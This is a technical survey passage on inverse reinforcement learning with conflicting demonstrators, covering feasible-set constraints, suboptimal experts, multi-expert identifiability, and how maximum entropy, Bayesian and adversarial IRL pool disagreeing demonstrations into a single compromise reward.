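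Kim and colleagues also suggest extra constraints that can rule out the constant reward. One is a margin against any action that no demonstrator took, which assumes that such actions are bad. In the obstacle example, this guarantees that left and right are both better than the middle only if the margin is larger than A's and B's allowances. With allowances of 0.1 and a margin of 0.05, even the constant reward satisfies the constraints. Another is a comparison, such as "demonstrator i does better than demonstrator j by at least 0.1". Comparisons can also expose a conflict. If A reports that left is better than right by at least 0.1 and B reports the opposite, the two inequalities add up to 0 ≥ 0.2, so no reward satisfies both.

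### When the set closes in on the right answer

Kim and colleagues' guarantees depend on an assumption they call dataset consistency. Under this assumption, there is a true optimal policy, and the allowances do not exclude any of the rewards that make it optimal (the target set). No single policy is optimal for both what A wants and what B wants. Anyone who applies the method to them therefore has to choose whose reward counts as true and set an allowance large enough to treat the other person's behaviour as a mistake.

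Under this assumption, a new demonstrator never enlarges the feasible set and never removes the target. She strictly shrinks the set if and only if her allowance ε′ is smaller than her largest gap under any reward that had survived so far. Kim and colleagues also give a sufficient condition that is easier to check:

ε′ < α / |Z|

Here Z is the set of state-action pairs that earlier demonstrators visited, and α is the share of her discounted time that the newcomer spends outside it. The proof uses a reward of 1/|Z| on every visited pair and zero elsewhere. All the earlier demonstrators are optimal under this reward, but the newcomer falls short by α/|Z|, so any allowance ε′ below that amount rules the reward out. This condition is demanding, since with 400 visited pairs and a newcomer who spends half her time on new ones, ε′ has to be below 0.00125. The threshold is so low partly because rewards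 are scaled to add up to 1, which makes them tiny on average in a large environment.

A smaller set isn't necessarily close to the right one. Kim and colleagues measure the remaining error by the largest gap that the truly optimal policy has under any surviving reward. They prove two bounds on it. The more straightforward one is

error ≤ min ( ‖d − d*‖₁ + ε )

where d* is the optimal occupancy measure, d ranges over all mixtures of the demonstrators' occupancy measures, and ε is the average allowance in the mixture. The error is small if some mixture of demonstrators behaves much like the optimal policy, even if no individual does. The proof uses the pooling identity again. The mixture's gap is at most its average allowance, and since no reward exceeds 1, switching from the mixture to the optimal policy changes the return by at most the distance between their occupancy measures.

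The other bound works even if all the demonstrators are far from optimal, as long as together they cover enough. A reward is bad if the optimal policy's gap under it is more than δ. For each bad reward, there must be a demonstrator k and a comparison reward r′ under which the optimal policy is optimal. Demonstrator k's gap under r′ must be at most δ below her allowance, and moving from r′ to the bad reward must raise the optimal policy's return by more than hers. Her gap under the bad reward then exceeds her allowance, which rules that reward out. When this holds for every bad reward, the error is at most δ. A finite number of demonstrators can be enough.

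This second guarantee is hard to use because the allowances have to be nearly exact. They must be large enough to include the true reward, but making them too large may let in bad rewards as well. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the right values may be unknown, and suggest starting with loose allowances and tightening them while monitoring validation performance and constraint violations. Violations alone can't prove that the allowances have become too tight, because a constant reward satisfies every constraint.

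### Comparisons with other methods

Kim and colleagues construct two small examples in which their method succeeds and others fail. In one, a single good demonstrator nearly always takes the best action, a₁, while many bad demonstrators always take a₂. The bad demonstrators have an allowance of 1, which excludes no rewards, so the feasible set depends only on the good demonstrator. The maximum entropy method used for comparison sets each demonstrator's rationality parameter from their allowance, but it still gives every bad demonstrator some weight, so enough of them can outweigh the good one.

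The other example concerns methods that fit a reward to rankings of demonstrations. Two demonstrators mostly choose a₂, and one always chooses the best action, a₁. All three rank above someone who chooses a₃. These rankings are correct, but they don't compare a₁ with a₂. Because a₂ appears in more of them, the fitted reward assigns all the reward to a₂ and none to a₁. The feasible-set method avoids this mistake because its input includes an allowance of 0 for the a₁ demonstrator, which the rankings lack. Both examples prove that these failures are possible, but don't measure how common they are.

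For a less contrived test, Kim and colleagues used a 20 by 20 grid with a goal in one corner and 20 portals that carry the traveller from one square to another. The demonstrators all want to reach the goal, but each knows only some of the portals and plans as if the others didn't exist. In one version the first demonstrator knows one portal, the next knows two, and so on up to 20. In the other, each demonstrator knows one portal that nobody else knows. The learner received 100 trajectories from each demonstrator and an allowance of 0.1 for everyone. These are the optimal policy's average gaps under the learned reward, over 20 random maps (lower is better):

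| Demonstrators' knowledge | Method | 1 demonstrator | 20 demonstrators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increasing | Feasible set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Increasing | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| One portal each | Feasible set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| One portal each | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

When each demonstrator knows only one portal, adding demonstrators barely improves the maximum entropy method, which fits a reward to their combined behaviour. The feasible-set method still improves a great deal, even with the same allowance for every demonstrator, so in practice it may not need allowances as exact as the theory requires.

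They ran a similar experiment with Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, on arithmetic problems that take one to five calls to tools such as "add" and "divide". Each of five simulated demonstrators knew one tool and wrote "unknown" in place of the others. The researchers then checked how often the trained model scored a correct solution higher than one with a single wrong tool name. With the feasible-set method, this happened 63.7% of the time with one demonstrator and 75.2% with five. Maximum entropy averaged 32.3%, which is worse than guessing.

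The cause of this difference is less clear. The feasible-set method also had a baseline answer that put "unknown" in every call, and its objective pushed the demonstrators' scores above the baseline's. Maximum entropy had no such baseline, so some of the advantage may come from the baseline rather than the constraints. Both experiments are good evidence that intersecting feasible sets can combine partial knowledge, but they give every demonstrator the same goal, so they don't test what happens when goals differ.

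### When the demonstrators do share a reward

If demonstrators share a reward, the differences in their behaviour are informative about that reward. In *Sub-optimal Experts mitigate Ambiguity in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024) study one optimal expert alongside others who are suboptimal by at most known amounts ξ. Their example is a racing team with professionals, test drivers and young talents. Suppose that a professional passes an obstacle on the left, a trainee passes it on the right, and rewards lie between 0 and 1. The professional's choice implies r(left) ≥ r(right). If the trainee is at most 0.5 worse, r(left) − r(right) can't exceed 0.5, which removes a quarter of the reward pairs that satisfy the first inequality. A bound of 0.1 would remove 81% of them.

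Because the learner knows which expert is optimal, this band includes only rewards under which that expert does at least as well as the other. A suboptimal expert is most useful when she acts differently from the optimal one and does almost as well. In states where the two act alike, her actions add nothing. If the learner instead knows that she is *at least* ξ worse, she is most informative when she acts differently and does much worse. Knowing that she is *exactly* ξ worse in every state is a stronger constraint, but it can leave no feasible reward, for example if the two experts act identically in some state.

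A useful value of ξ can be hard to find without knowing the reward. For an expert who shares the reward but uses a discount factor γ′ instead of γ, Poiani and colleagues derive the bound

ξ = 2|γ − γ′| / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ′))

With discount factors of 0.9 and 0.8, this comes to 10, which is the highest return possible when rewards go up to 1, so it excludes nothing. With 0.9 and 0.89, it is about 1.8. Suboptimal experts don't reduce the data the learner needs in the worst case. They can increase it a lot if they take some actions only rarely, because the learner has to estimate how often those actions occur.

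Experts in different environments can narrow the reward down much further. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that experts share a reward but face different transition probabilities or have different discount factors. Each expert maximises the reward plus λ times the entropy of her policy, which is a bonus for varying her actions. If such an expert follows policy π, any choice of state values v gives exactly one compatible reward:

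r(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) v(s′)

where T gives the transition probabilities in her environment. One expert therefore leaves one unknown for each state. A second expert gives another expression for the same reward, with her own values v. Setting the two expressions equal gives one linear equation for every state and action, with 2|S| unknowns in total, where |S| is the number of states. The two experts determine the reward up to a constant if and only if the matrix of these equations has rank 2|S| − 1. This is equivalent to the condition that Cao, Cohen and Szpruch had given earlier, but it is easier to check.

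Rolland and colleagues generated 100 random examples with 18 states and five actions, and the rank was the required 35 every time. In a 10 by 10 grid, two experts were enough to recover the reward up to a constant when their moves went wrong at different rates or when they had different discount factors. But no number of experts is enough if the state includes something that changes independently of everything else, such as the wind or the stock market.

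Even then, a learner may not need the exact reward. In a windy grid, demonstrations from four experts who faced different wind distributions did not determine the reward, but any reward that fitted all four gave an optimal policy under other wind distributions. Knowing the form of the reward also helps. In a model of company investment, the rank was 552, below the 799 needed to identify the reward. Two experts were enough to determine it exactly when it was assumed to be a weighted sum of three known features (sales, existing capital and investment).

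The rank condition is a yes-or-no test, which can be misleading when data are limited. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proposes a graded measure, the second principal angle between the two experts' transition laws. The learned reward transfers better to a new environment when this angle is larger, and the angle is small whenever the two laws are similar. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Villin, Freihaut and colleagues let the learner choose where the expert demonstrates next. The learner tries each available environment in turn, then repeatedly picks the one with the most information left to gain. In their experiments, this method learned an equally transferable reward with as little as a fifth of the demonstrations that the alternatives needed.

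The behaviour of entropy-regularised experts can reveal that they don't share a reward. Each environment has only one optimal policy for a given reward, discount factor and λ, so if A and B have the same discount factor and λ but follow different policies in the same environment, their rewards must differ. If two experts have different rewards and act in different environments, the equations usually have no exact solution. Small errors in the estimated policies have the same effect, however, so a poor fit doesn't prove that the rewards differ.

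With ordinary optimality constraints, there may be no poor fit to notice. Suppose an observer sees the first cyclist take the street in a town where the canal takes two steps, and sees the one who hates traffic take the canal in another town where it takes three. The observer assumes that they share a reward and sets the office weight to 1. If s is the street weight and c the canal weight, the two choices require

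s ≥ 1.9c − 0.9 and s ≤ 2.71c − 1.71

Both inequalities can hold only if s and c are at least 1. Every reward that explains both riders therefore makes travelling at least as good as being at the office, which isn't true for either of them.

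## How maximum entropy and Bayesian methods average conflicting demonstrations

If demonstrations must be exactly optimal, a single pass by B on the right rules out every reward that prefers the left. Maximum entropy and Bayesian methods don't rule these rewards out, because they give every action some probability under every reward. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that any set of demonstrations is therefore possible under the maximum entropy model, even if it isn't optimal for any non-trivial reward. But a model with only one reward can account for disagreement only by treating part of it as noise. The learned reward is then a compromise, which can be derived with a little algebra.

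### Why only the average matters

The maximum entropy model gives a path ζ with feature counts f_ζ the probability

P(ζ | θ) = exp(θ · f_ζ) / Z(θ), where Z(θ) = Σ exp(θ · f_ζ′)

The sum runs over all possible paths ζ′, so that the probabilities add up to 1. If f̃ is the average feature count of the demonstrations, their average log-probability is

L(θ) = θ · f̃ − log Z(θ)

The best weights are the ones that maximise L. The derivative of the first term is f̃. The derivative of log Z is

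∇ log Z(θ) = Σ f_ζ exp(θ · f_ζ) / Z(θ) = Σ P(ζ | θ) f_ζ

which is the average feature count under the model, E_θ[f]. The gradient is therefore observed minus expected feature counts:

∇L(θ) = f̃ − E_θ[f]

A fitting algorithm raises a feature's weight when its average is higher in the demonstrations than under the model, lowers the weight when the average is lower, and stops when the averages match for every feature. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) uses the same likelihood and gradient, so this is still the standard form nearly two decades later.

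The demonstrations affect L only through f̃. If demonstrator k supplies a share λ_k of them and has average feature counts f̃_k, then f̃ = λ₁f̃₁ + … + λ_K f̃_K. Any two sets of demonstrations with the same f̃ therefore lead to the same fit. Suppose the only feature in the obstacle example is the robot's position, which is −1 on the left, 0 in the middle and 1 on the right. Forty passes on the left and 60 on the right have an average position of 0.2. So do 20 passes on the right and 80 crashes in the middle, so the learner would infer the same reward from both sets.

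*Maximum Entropy Semi-Supervised Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that the expected feature count "effectively summarizes the behavior of the expert". That is reasonable for one expert and well-chosen features, but a feature count averaged over a group can describe behaviour unlike that of any member.

Gleave and Toyer reach the same gradient without starting from a reward. They look for the most random policy whose feature expectations match those of the demonstrations, meaning the one with the largest discounted sum of action entropies. The reward weights appear only as Lagrange multipliers, which penalise a mismatch in each feature. The fitted reward is therefore whatever reproduces the pooled behaviour, and the derivation does not assume that anyone actually has that reward.

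To find the policy for a given reward, they use soft value iteration. It resembles ordinary planning, except that the logarithm of a sum of exponentials replaces the maximum over actions:

V(s) = log Σ_a exp Q(s, a)

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)]

π(a | s) = exp( Q(s, a) − V(s) )

The algorithm alternates between computing this policy for the current weights and adjusting the weights along the gradient. In deterministic environments this version agrees with the path formula. When outcomes are random, the path formula can assign a high probability to lucky outcomes just because their returns are high, as if the demonstrator could choose them. An example is a shortcut that sometimes ends in disaster, where the lucky trips can get a high probability. Both versions use the same average from the demonstrations, so choosing the better one doesn't help when demonstrations conflict.

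A neural network in place of the weighted sum of features doesn't help either. With enough data, Gleave and Toyer's log-likelihood becomes, apart from a constant,

L(θ) = Σ ρ̄(s, a) r_θ(s, a) − E[V(s₀)]

where ρ̄ is the occupancy measure of all the demonstrations together and s₀ is the starting state. A more flexible reward function can capture more detail about the pool, but ρ̄ contains no information about who did what.

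### One policy for the whole group

Suppose there is a separate feature for every combination of state and action. Matching all the features then means matching the whole pooled occupancy measure, ρ̄ = λ₁ρ₁ + … + λ_K ρ_K. Only one policy that depends on the current state alone can do this, at least in the states that somebody visits:

π̄(a | s) = Σ λ_k ρ_k(s) π_k(a | s) / Σ λ_k ρ_k(s)

Here ρ_k(s) is the discounted time that demonstrator k spends in state s. The policy averages the demonstrators' action probabilities in each state, weighting each demonstrator by their share of the data from that state.

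The formula works because the discounted time in a state must equal the probability of starting there plus the discounted arrivals. This condition is linear, so if every demonstrator's occupancy measure satisfies it, their weighted average ρ̄ does too. A policy that takes each action with probability equal to its share of ρ̄ in that state then reproduces ρ̄ exactly.

The weighting by visits can nearly erase a preference. Suppose there is a café on the canal. The cyclist who hates traffic passes it every morning and never stops. The other cyclist rides along the canal only one morning in ten, but always stops at the café. If each supplies half the data, the combined policy stops with probability

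(0.1 × 1 + 1 × 0) / (0.1 + 1) = 9%

Half the cyclists always stop at the café when they pass it, but the combined policy nearly always rides past.

The combined policy can also produce trips that nobody took. Suppose there are two obstacles in a row, with a spot between them that everyone passes through. A goes left around both and B goes right around both. If they supply equal amounts of data, the combined policy goes left or right with equal probability at each obstacle, so half of its trips go left around one and right around the other. No reward on individual states and actions can discourage these zigzags without also affecting the steps that A and B took. Abbeel and Ng's method can avoid the problem because it may return a mixture of several policies, and a robot can pick one at the start of a trip and keep to it. Ziebart and colleagues wanted a single stochastic policy instead, to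 remove the ambiguity about which mixture to use.

They also point out that once the feature expectations match, the learner does as well as the demonstrated behaviour "regardless of the actual reward weights". With several demonstrators, this guarantee applies to their average. Suppose A supplies 40% of the passes and B supplies 60%, and each always takes their preferred side. The learner then averages 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × (−1) = −0.2 per pass under A's reward and 0.2 under B's. This is fair in one sense, since each person gets their way as often as they appear in the data. But the guarantee only holds if the features cover everything A and B care about, and if the robot follows the fitted policy instead of maximising the fitted reward.

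### How disagreement turns into weak preferences

Now suppose that A and B are Boltzmann-rational with β = 2, and leave out the middle route. A's reward is 2 units higher on the left than on the right, so after multiplying by β her gap is +4, and B's is −4. A goes left with probability 1/(1 + e⁻⁴), which is 98.2%, and B goes left 1.8% of the time. If A makes 75% of the passes, the share that go left is

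0.75 × 0.982 + 0.25 × 0.018 = 0.741

A single Boltzmann chooser goes left 74.1% of the time if the reward gap between left and right is log(0.741/0.259), or about 1.05, so the learner infers this gap. If A and B make equal numbers of passes, 50% of the passes go left and the fitted gap is zero.

The weighted average of the two real gaps is 0.75 × 4 − 0.25 × 4 = 2, so the fit does not average the rewards. It averages the choice probabilities and then looks for a single reward that would produce them. The difference grows with the strength of the preferences:

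| Real gaps (75% and 25% of passes) | Average gap | Share going left | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 and −1 | 0.5 | 61.6% | 0.47 |
| +4 and −4 | 2 | 74.1% | 1.05 |
| +40 and −40 | 20 | 75.0% | 1.10 |

When preferences are weak, the fitted gap is close to the average gap, which is part of why pooling can be justified when demonstrators differ only slightly. When preferences are strong, each person consistently takes one side, so the fit essentially depends on how many passes each person makes. A makes three times as many passes as B, so the fitted gap approaches log 3.

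The fitted chooser also looks much less competent than either demonstrator. With a gap of 1.05, someone who prefers the left goes right 26% of the time, whereas A and B each take their less preferred side on fewer than 2% of passes. To explain the data as mistakes by someone with A's reward, the learner would need a β of about 0.53 instead of 2. A researcher who saw only this result might conclude that the demonstrators were careless.

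This matters when the situation changes. Suppose a puddle on the left lowers everyone's reward there by 1 unit, or 2 after multiplying by β. A's gap falls to 2 and B's to −6, so 66% of their passes still go left. A learner given the puddle's exact penalty, but starting from a gap of 1.05, now has a gap of −0.95 and predicts that only 28% will go left. A robot that maximises this reward will switch to the right, even though A made three quarters of the passes and still prefers the left. The learned reward matched the pooled demonstrations perfectly before the puddle appeared, so testing it on more passes of the original kind would not have revealed the problem.

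Researchers often train a policy to maximise the learned reward, and then only the sign of the fitted gap matters in a simple choice like this one, not its size. The robot always goes left if 51% of the passes go left, and always goes right if the share falls to 49%. A modest amount of data can therefore have a large effect. Alipanah (2025), in *Vulnerabilities in Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Demonstrations*, found that even a small minority of malicious demonstrations can severely degrade the policy that results from maximum entropy IRL.

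### Crashes that nobody demonstrated

Bring back the middle route, and let A go left on 40 passes and B go right on 60. Position is again the only feature. The reward for a route at position x is wx, so the model gives it a probability proportional to exp(wx). The average position in the demonstrations is 0.2, so w has to satisfy

(eʷ − e⁻ʷ) / (eʷ + 1 + e⁻ʷ) = 0.2

The solution is w ≈ 0.305. The fitted policy goes left 24% of the time and right 44%, which gives the correct average position, but it goes straight into the obstacle the remaining 32% of the time.

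A policy that maximises this reward never crashes, because 0.305x is highest on the right, but this safety is an accident of the uneven split between demonstrations. With a 50/50 split, w is zero and all three routes have the same reward, so even a policy that is optimal under the learned reward can crash every time.

The missing information is that both demonstrators stayed away from the centre. A second feature, the distance from the centre |x|, can represent this because it is 1 on either side and 0 in the middle. A's real reward is then 10|x| − x − 10 and B's is 10|x| + x − 10, so the features now cover everything either demonstrator cares about. The average distance in the demonstrations is exactly 1. The model can match this only by giving the middle route zero probability, so the weight on distance keeps growing during fitting. At a weight of 5, the crash rate is already 0.3%. The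 weight on position settles at half of log(60/40), or about 0.2, which reproduces the 40/60 split.

The robot's behaviour determines how well each demonstrator does under their own reward:

| Robot's behaviour | Left | Middle | Right | A's average reward | B's average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the mix of demonstrations | 40% | 0% | 60% | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| Follows the fitted policy, position only | 24% | 32% | 44% | −3.4 | −3.0 |
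| Follows the fitted policy, position and distance | 40% | almost 0% | 60% | about −0.2 | about 0.2 |
| Maximises either fitted reward | 0% | 0% | 100% | −1 | 1 |

Ziebart and colleagues' guarantee covers only rewards that are weighted sums of the features. Neither A's reward nor B's is a weighted sum of position alone, so the second row is consistent with the guarantee.

Conflict only partly explains the crashes. If B had made every pass, the average position would be 1, w would grow without limit and the crashes would disappear, even with position as the only feature. So the disagreement does expose the gap in the feature set. But C, who tosses a coin because she has no preference, would cause crashes too. The crashes depend on passes going to both sides, whether or not anyone prefers a side.

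A different way to understand the crashes is through the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how badly one probability distribution approximates another. If p is the distribution of demonstrated paths and P_θ is the model's, the divergence is

D(p ‖ P_θ) = Σ p(ζ) log( p(ζ) / P_θ(ζ) )

This divergence equals a term that doesn't depend on θ, minus the average log-probability L(θ), so the weights that make the demonstrations most probable also bring the model closest to the data by this measure. In a random environment the path probabilities also include the transitions, but those don't depend on θ. *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference* (2025) defines the maximum entropy IRL problem as minimising the divergence from the expert's distribution of paths to the model's.

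KL divergence penalizes leaving out a demonstrated route much more than adding crashes. A model that never goes left has an infinite divergence from the demonstrations because it gives no probability to 40 of the 100 passes. The position-only fit crashes on almost a third of its passes, but its divergence is only about 0.40, because crashes increase the divergence only by taking probability away from the other routes. The divergence doesn't reflect that, for A and B, hitting the obstacle is far worse than passing it on the wrong side.

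Snoswell and colleagues prove that, of all the distributions over paths that match the observed feature averages, the maximum entropy model is the one closest to what the environment's dynamics alone would produce. In the obstacle example, the dynamics favour none of the three routes, so on their own they would give each a probability of one third. Position provides almost no information about the middle route, and the fitted crash rate of 32% is close to the one third the model would have given without any data.

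With both position and distance, the divergence approaches zero. A single reward fits the pooled passes as well as any model could, even though A and B disagree completely about which side to take. A good fit is therefore not evidence that the demonstrators agree.

The same issue arises when the features have moral content. *Inverse Norm Conflict Resolution* learns how much weight an agent should give to each of several moral or social norms. It does this by minimising a cost based on the relative entropy (KL divergence) between a policy that encodes the observed behaviour and the best norm-following policy. If the observed behaviour came from several people who ranked the norms differently, this kind of fit would still produce one set of weights, and a good match to the pooled behaviour would not show that anyone endorsed those weights.

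Another option is to alter the dataset so that a neural network can fit it. *Imitation Learning with Inconsistent Demonstrations through Uncertainty-based Data Manipulation* does this for conflicts between equivalent actions, such as passing an obstacle on either side. In tests on real robots, the resulting policies consistently achieved their objectives. This editing loses nothing that matters for C, but for A and B it would remove the crashes by discarding the evidence that one of them wanted the other side.

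### False confidence in Bayesian IRL

Bayesian IRL returns a probability distribution over rewards, so one might expect the distribution to be wide when demonstrators disagree. In Ramachandran and Amir's model, the likelihood of a reward R is the product of the Boltzmann probabilities of all the observed actions. If n(s, a) is the number of times that anyone took action a in state s, then

log P(demonstrations | R) = Σ n(s, a) log P(a | s, R)

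The counts are totals over all the demonstrators, so the likelihood again does not depend on who did what. For a single choice, such as the one at the obstacle, this likelihood is the same as the maximum entropy one.

Suppose that half of n passes go left and half go right, and let g be the gap between the rewards for left and right, with β already included. If σ(g) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵍ) is the probability of going left, the log-likelihood is

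(n/2) log σ(g) + (n/2) log(1 − σ(g))

The log-likelihood is highest at g = 0, where its second derivative is −n/4. With a flat prior and a reasonably large n, the posterior is therefore close to a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 2/√n, which is 0.2 after 100 passes and 0.02 after 10,000.

This calculation doesn't use A's real gap of +4 or B's of −4, so gaps of ±40 would lead to the same posterior if the passes still split evenly. After 100 passes, the data are more than 10⁵⁷ times as likely under a gap of 0 as under a gap of 4, so the posterior gives almost no probability to anyone having A's real preference. If C had made all the passes, the posterior would be the same, and it would be correct.

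Collecting more data makes the problem worse. A standard result in statistics is that if no model in a family is correct, the posterior generally still concentrates on the one closest to the data in KL divergence. For the 75/25 mixture of A and B, it concentrates on a gap of 1.05, with a standard deviation of about 2.3/√n. This standard deviation measures how precisely the data determine the best single reward, not how much the demonstrators differ from each other.

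The prior doesn't prevent this, because with enough data the likelihood outweighs any prior that gives some probability to gaps near zero. Ruling those gaps out leads to a different mistake. Suppose the prior allows only gaps of +4 and −4, with equal probability. If 52 of the 100 passes go left, the posterior odds in favour of +4 are e¹⁶ to 1, or nearly nine million to one. Moving four passes from left to right reverses those odds, so the learner switches from near certainty about A's reward to near certainty about B's.

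Accounting for the remaining uncertainty doesn't prevent the crashes either. With position as the only feature, 40 passes on the left and 60 on the right give a posterior for w centred near 0.305, with a standard deviation of about 0.13. Across the middle 95% of that posterior, the fitted policy's crash rate is between 30% and 33%. A cautious designer who checked many plausible rewards instead of only the best-fitting one would find that nearly all led to the same behaviour.

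If the recordings include names, we can detect the error by looking at each person's choices. Suppose A made 50 of the 100 passes and went left every time. With a gap of zero, the probability of this is about one in 10¹⁵, so the single-reward model of independent coin tosses must be wrong. The narrow posterior is therefore not trustworthy, which we couldn't have learned from the pooled totals. A's choices still don't establish that A would mind going right.

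### Testing the effect with conflicting goals

In *Conflicting demonstrations in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Labbé (2023) tested how well maximum entropy IRL works when demonstrators have different goals. The environment was a grid with random starting points and several coloured goal squares, and each agent's reward function prioritised a different colour. Labbé trained the agents by value iteration, a standard planning method, and recorded their trajectories. Labbé then mixed the trajectories in various proportions, ran maximum entropy IRL on the mixture, trained a new agent on the recovered reward, and compared its trajectories with those of the original agents.

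One of the comparisons uses dynamic time warping, a way to measure the distance between two paths that may differ in speed or length. It pairs the steps of the two paths in order, and can match one step with several. The distance is the smallest total difference any such pairing gives. If two agents follow the same route, the distance between their paths is zero, even if one agent pauses. Labbé also counted how often the new agent reached each goal.

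In the severely conflicting scenario, Labbé concluded from the distances that conflict significantly impairs the algorithm's ability to recover the reward, as the averaging result would suggest. But the distances reflect both the algorithm's errors and the fact that one agent can't follow two routes at once. Suppose the two original agents want different things and their routes are 10 units apart. A learner that copies each of them half the time is 5 units from each on average, and one that always copies the first is 0 units from the first and 10 from the second. The thesis also reports slightly more optimistic results with more than two goals.

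Labbé's second finding is that when some demonstrations lead to an easy goal and others to a difficult one, the easy goal can make the algorithm significantly worse at recovering the reward for the difficult one. Averaging doesn't fully explain this, because if the features distinguish the two goals, an exact fit raises the weight of the difficult goal until the fitted policy spends as much time there as the demonstrators did.

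The final training step may explain part of it. Value iteration finds a policy that maximises the recovered reward, so even a small difference in value can send the agent to the same goal on every trip from a given starting point. Suppose the recovered reward is 1 for reaching either goal, and the easy goal is three steps away while the hard one is eight. With γ = 0.9, their discounted values are 0.73 and 0.43, so the new agent always goes to the easy goal, even if half of the demonstrations from that square went to the hard one.

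Snoswell and colleagues found that the published maximum entropy algorithms, and most implementations available online, only approximate the model's expected feature counts. Their exact version learned better rewards. Researchers who use an approximate implementation could therefore mistake its errors for effects of conflicting demonstrations, unless they also run it on consistent ones.

Labbé's third finding fits the theory most directly. It made no apparent difference whether the conflicting demonstrations came from two agents or from one agent with two goals. Demonstrations enter the gradient only as average feature counts, so if one agent's trajectories have the same averages as the combined trajectories of two agents, the fitted reward must be the same. Any difference would have to come from chance variation in the trajectories or from the implementation. Labbé gives the example of a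 driver who doesn't always buy groceries at the same store. Maximum entropy IRL would treat that driver's trips exactly as if they came from two people who each always shop at a different store.

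## What adversarial methods learn from mixed demonstrations

To fit a reward, maximum entropy IRL has to calculate the average behaviour its model predicts. This is easy in a small grid but impractical for a robot with unknown dynamics. Adversarial IRL trains a policy alongside the reward and uses the policy's behaviour instead. When demonstrations conflict, its ideal solution is the same compromise that maximum entropy IRL reaches. But training may not reach that solution, and the policy may copy one demonstrator and ignore the other.

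### How adversarial IRL works

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, took the discriminator from generative adversarial networks (GANs), where it judges the output of another network, the generator. In their method, AIRL, the policy is the generator, and the discriminator has a particular form:

D(s, a, s′) = exp f(s, a, s′) / ( exp f(s, a, s′) + π(a|s) )

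D is the estimated probability that a step came from a demonstration, and π(a|s) is the policy's current probability of taking that action. Since the policy is known, the discriminator only has to learn f, which has two parts:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s, a) + γh(s′) − h(s)

Here g is the learned reward. The terms in h have the same form as potential shaping, so they can absorb differences in value between states that would otherwise distort g.

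Training starts with a random policy and repeats a short loop. The policy acts in the environment, and the discriminator trains on its steps and the demonstrators' steps by logistic regression. Each of the policy's steps then earns a reward of log D − log(1 − D), and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm improves the policy with those rewards. Substituting the formula for D gives

log D − log(1 − D) = f − log π(a|s)

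so the policy maximises f plus a bonus for varying its actions, which is the maximum entropy objective again.

A design that preceded AIRL evaluated whole trajectories instead of single steps. When Fu and colleagues tested it on a simulated running robot called HalfCheetah, it scored −670.7, while AIRL scored 1,839.8.

They also proved that if the true reward and g both depend only on the state, then in suitable deterministic environments g equals the true reward up to a constant. If g can also depend on actions, it may simply reward whatever the demonstrator did in the original environment. In one test they learned a reward from a four-legged robot, then disabled two of its legs and trained a new policy. It scored 130.3 with the state-only reward and 315.5 with the true reward. A policy copied from the original robot by generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which uses a discriminator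 but doesn't recover a reward, scored −58.8. With all four legs working, GAIL had done about as well as AIRL. So a method can produce a good policy for the training environment without learning a reward that works elsewhere.

### The ideal solution for pooled demonstrations

Let ρ̄ be the pooled occupancy measure of the demonstrations and ρ_π that of the policy. If the discriminator is as accurate as possible, D = ρ̄/(ρ̄ + ρ_π), and the policy's reward for a step is

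log( ρ̄(s, a) / ρ_π(s, a) )

This is positive for steps that are commoner in the demonstrations than in the policy's behaviour, and negative for steps that are rarer.

Suppose again that A passes the obstacle on the left 40 times and B passes it on the right 60 times. If the policy currently goes left 90% of the time, its reward is log(0.4/0.9) = −0.81 on the left and log(0.6/0.1) = 1.79 on the right, so it learns to go right more often. When it goes left 40% of the time, both rewards are zero, so neither side is favored, and the discriminator does no better than chance.

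For a single expert with policy π_E, Fu and colleagues show that f equals log π_E(a|s) at this point. The same argument works for a pool, with the policy π̄ that reproduces the mixture in place of π_E:

f*(s, a) = log π̄(a|s)

In the obstacle example, f is −0.92 on the left, −0.51 on the right and minus infinity in the middle. The gap of 0.41 between the sides is log(60/40), the same as in the maximum entropy fit.

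A state-only reward can rule this solution out. Suppose the two cyclists start from two houses, each next to both the street and the canal. The first cyclist always takes the street, and makes 90 trips from the first house and 10 from the second. The second always takes the canal, and makes 10 trips from the first house and 90 from the second. In the pooled data, the street is used on 90% of trips from the first house and 10% from the second. But with a state-only g, the log-odds of choosing the street are γ(h(street) − h(canal)), which is the same at both houses. The closest fit is a policy that takes each route half the time from either house. Neither cyclist's trips would cause this problem alone. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) repeats the guarantee that AIRL identifies a state-only reward up to a constant, but that guarantee assumes one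 true reward, and the two cyclists have different rewards.

### Covering every behaviour or copying one

The policy's average reward, with an ideal discriminator, is the sum of ρ_π log(ρ̄/ρ_π), after rescaling both occupancy measures to add up to 1. This is minus the KL divergence from the policy to the demonstrations:

D(ρ_π ‖ ρ̄) = Σ ρ_π(s, a) log( ρ_π(s, a) / ρ̄(s, a) )

Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu (2019) prove in *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* that AIRL minimises the reverse of the divergence that maximum entropy IRL minimises. *Understanding Hindsight Goal Relabeling from a Divergence Minimization Perspective* (2022) gives the same result. Both papers link GAIL to the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure that compares each distribution with the average of the two.

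Forward KL, the direction used in maximum entropy methods, pushes a learner to cover every demonstrated behaviour. Reverse KL imposes an infinite penalty for doing something no demonstrator did, but only a finite one for leaving a behaviour out, so it can favour copying one behaviour well. Researchers call these tendencies mode-covering and mode-seeking.

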